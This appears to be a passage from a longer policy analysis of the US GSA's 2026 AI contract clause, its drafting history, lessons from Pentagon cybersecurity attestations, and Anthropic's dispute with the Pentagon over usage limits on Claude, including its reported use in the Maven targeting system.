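California used legislation to put a term into AI licences. The US government can also set terms as a customer, by refusing to buy from companies that reject them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies buy from, has written an AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause became mandatory in new GSA contracts on 19 October 2026. It passes duties up the supply chain, from the agency that uses a model to the company that sells it and then to that company's suppliers.

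### What the clause requires

GSA issued the clause in memorandum RGO-2026-01 as a "class deviation", which changes its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), staff may use a deviation immediately and must use it from a set date. It lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. Staff may also add it to existing contracts, normally giving the contractor something in return.

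The clause covers purchases of large language models, chatbots, AI agents and similar products, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It also covers document and productivity software if a language model is a material feature. In both cases, the clause applies only if government data goes into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses AI only internally, for example to draft its own emails, is normally exempt.

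Suppose the hospital in the earlier example belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs and buys its discharge software through a GSA contract. The software company is now a government contractor, and it must:

- pass the clause on to certain subcontractors
- use its best efforts to vet and oversee them
- tell the government's contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours
- demonstrate compliance through its subcontracts, written statements from subcontractors (attestations) and records of its own checks
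- give the hospital guidance and technical help where compliance depends on how the hospital sets up the model.

Anthropic's Bedrock terms don't require it to report newly discovered flaws, but the GSA clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its outputs less truthful (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). By then, a hospital may have been using the worse model for weeks.

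Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old. The trial should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company decides when to retire the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor once it is available.

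For example, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor bound by the clause would have had until 7 October to tell the hospital, leaving 54 days before the retirement. That is long enough for a 30-day trial, but only because Anthropic gave two months' notice.

The government may run its own automated tests on the product as its staff use it, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on the software company's reports. The contractor must do its best to provide the tools for these tests. A test with 1,000 invented doctors' notes could show how often the software changes a dose. If the results are bad, the government can suspend use of the model at any time.

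### Which firms the duties reach

The contractor must bind subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, but the clause counts a firm as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. The chipmaker Nvidia had asked for a similar limit, telling GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

That rule suits the clause's main purpose, protecting data, but works less well for the model's behaviour. If the software company uses Anthropic's own API, the discharge notes reach Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic probably has to accept the clause. If the company uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS handles the notes and Anthropic can't see them. Anthropic could then argue that it isn't a subcontractor, even though it would probably be the first to know that an update had weakened the model's safeguards. The software company would still have to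 report the change within seven days of identifying it, but might never notice it.

Even when the clause should apply to the developer, the contractor has to get the developer to agree to it. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives an example based on an earlier draft of the clause, in which a 200-person company sells a document analysis tool to Veterans Affairs. The company has to vouch for its AI provider, but it gets the model through a click-through agreement that it can't negotiate.

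The final clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms, which protects the government from terms buried in the contractor's paperwork. The clause can't by itself bind a developer that never agreed to it, for the same reason that the patient can't enforce Anthropic's usage policy. If the developer's terms allow a use of data that the clause forbids, the contractor has to renegotiate, find another model or breach its contract with the government.

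GSA's size may help contractors get developers to agree to the clause's terms. GSA planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts that agencies across the government buy from. A developer loses little by turning down one 200-person company, but if it turns down every contractor on the Schedule, it could lose all the agencies that buy its model that way.

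### How the drafts changed

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. It published a second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms behind the contractor | The contractor answers for any firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Duties depend on whether a firm is the developer, operator, integrator or service provider | Duties reach subcontractors that work on the AI and handle government data |
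| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening based on risk | Some foreign-control rules, which contractors needn't pass on for fully open models |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | Principles kept | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removing the AI after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

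If the hospital's order were worth $2 million, the cap would limit the software company's liability for these costs to $500,000.

Many of the industry's objections were about control. The June draft's requirements had to pass through the whole supply chain, including firms with no government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The draft also called for attestations from the developer, operator, integrator and service provider (*GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

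Palantir, which sells data analysis software that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does. Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open-weight model may never receive government data or have any relationship with the government, so the publisher couldn't accept the duties and contractors couldn't use its model. Will (2026) reports both arguments in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers. The software industry group BSA wanted to exempt most service providers because it thought they probably couldn't comply.

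These companies would benefit from lighter duties, but they are right that a contractor can't report a change it doesn't know about or fix a model it can't retrain. Accepting both Palantir's and Nvidia's arguments, however, would leave the hospital with nobody to hold to the promise, because the platform could say it didn't build the model and the developer could say it never saw the data. The final clause keeps the contractor responsible but requires only its best efforts in vetting subcontractors, so a contractor that tried and failed to get facts from a developer may still have complied.

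Civil liberties groups objected to the neutrality rules. The March draft barred contractors from favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". That language has gone, but the clause still allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which it doesn't define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. The March draft also didn't require the government to disclose its tests, so a contractor could have lost the use of its product over a standard it had never seen.

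### What defence contracts show about attestations

The GSA clause accepts subcontractors' own statements as evidence of compliance. The Pentagon relied on contractors' statements about cybersecurity for years.

The Pentagon's clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires companies to protect sensitive but unclassified military information. They must meet 110 security requirements from the government's standards agency, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and include the clause in subcontracts that involve the same information. Companies had until the end of 2017 to meet the requirements, but the Pentagon mostly relied on their own assurances that they had done so.

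In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general visited a small group of contractors and found that they hadn't consistently put the required protections in place. For example, some didn't use multi-factor authentication or fix known weaknesses in their networks. The group was too small to show how common these failings were across the industry.

From late 2020, many contractors had to score their own security on a scale from −203 to 110 and report the result to the Pentagon. One of them, MORSECORP, reported 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. The Department of Justice announced in March 2025 that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

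A penalty of that size can deter false statements if the government finds enough of them. Suppose a contractor saves $400,000 by skipping security work and would pay $4.6 million if caught. Lying is profitable only if the chance of being caught is below about 9 percent. But the government can't tell from a company's score alone whether the score is false, so somebody has to inspect the company's systems or report the false score.

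The Pentagon therefore created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) and began adding it to contracts on 10 November 2025. The first year relied mainly on self-assessments. The schedule then called for outside assessors, starting in November 2026, to certify many of the companies that handle more sensitive information. A certificate lasts three years, and a senior official must confirm each year that the company still complies.

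Certification is a better check than a company's own score, although the company chooses and pays its assessor, as the Gujarat plants did before the trial. The Pentagon didn't start requiring certification until about eight years after the 2017 deadline. Assessors had a fixed list of 110 requirements, but there is no comparable list for judging whether a model's safeguards have weakened.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

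The government can also use its position as a customer to remove a developer's safety rules. Anthropic had sold Claude to the military on the condition that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In July 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Claude was already available on classified networks through Palantir.

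In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the military but refused to drop its two limits. In late February Hegseth gave the company until the afternoon of the 27th to agree. The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the day before the deadline. He pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to label the company a risk while treating Claude as essential.

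On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. According to its chief executive, Sam Altman, the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance.

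The designation put far more than one contract at risk for Anthropic. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. If a defence company paid Anthropic $10 million a year, including $1 million for Pentagon work, Anthropic would lose the full $10 million on Hegseth's reading and $1 million on its own. On either reading, the designation works much like a pass-through clause, because it makes the military's contractors enforce the government's decision against a firm further up the supply chain.

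Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation challenged in her court. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position, and noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second procurement law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a war than to Anthropic's financial losses. By April the two courts had reached opposite interim rulings, and neither had finally decided whether the government may treat a supplier's usage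 limits as a security risk.

The GSA released its first draft a week after the president's order. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places it in the context of the government's break with Anthropic. The draft gave the government a licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It didn't require suppliers to retrain their models, so it could have left in place refusals built into a model's weights, but probably not usage policies or added filters.

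In June, GSA dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The change matters to developers that never deal with the government directly. Under the March wording, the software company might have had to promise the hospital that Claude would ignore Anthropic's rules, while also promising Anthropic that the hospital would follow them.

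### Should the supplier or the state set the limits?

The government argues that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the military may do, and that a company shouldn't be able to add its own restrictions, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. It also argues that commanders need to know a system will work in an emergency without having to ask the supplier whether a use is acceptable. Pentagon officials said that they had no plans for illegal mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, and that a promise of lawful use should therefore have been enough.

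Amodei accepted that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent that. His argument for the limit on weapons was mainly that current models make too many mistakes to choose targets alone, and he wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

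The government's argument is strong against a supplier that might switch off a system mid-operation, but weaker against one that states its limits before the sale, because the Pentagon can then buy something else. Amodei's reliability argument resembles an ordinary product warning, such as a manufacturer's refusal to certify a truck for a heavier load. The surveillance limit is harder to defend this way, since Claude might do surveillance well. That limit rests on the view that a company may refuse to take part in legal activity it considers wrong.

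One company's limit on the use of its model can't stop the government from doing what the limit forbids. If Anthropic refuses the work and OpenAI or another developer accepts it, only the supplier changes. A law on buying personal data would bind every agency and supplier.

### What Anthropic could learn about Claude in Maven

Claude reportedly ran in Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help the military identify targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began the day after the president's order, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

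One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

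Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons depends on what the human approving targets does. If 20 officers split the approval of 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Two officers would have less than three minutes per target, which may be too little to notice that a building on an old target list is now a school. Both arrangements keep a human in the decision, and Anthropic can't tell them apart without knowing how many officers there were and what they checked.

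The military has good reasons not to give a supplier facts that could reveal how it plans attacks. GSA's rules for civilian agencies protect data in a similar way. The March draft allowed a supplier's staff to read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. Such limits make it harder for a developer to investigate misuse.

The final GSA clause requires contractors to provide records of what an AI agent did, where it looked for information and which human reviewers had access, as far as the system records this. The government receives these records and can use them to check the contractor, but the developer still can't check how the government uses the AI. A military contract could instead let an official with security clearance, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, compare the records with the agreed limits and tell the developer only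 whether there had been a breach. The Pentagon would have to agree to that check, and in February it wouldn't accept the limits themselves.
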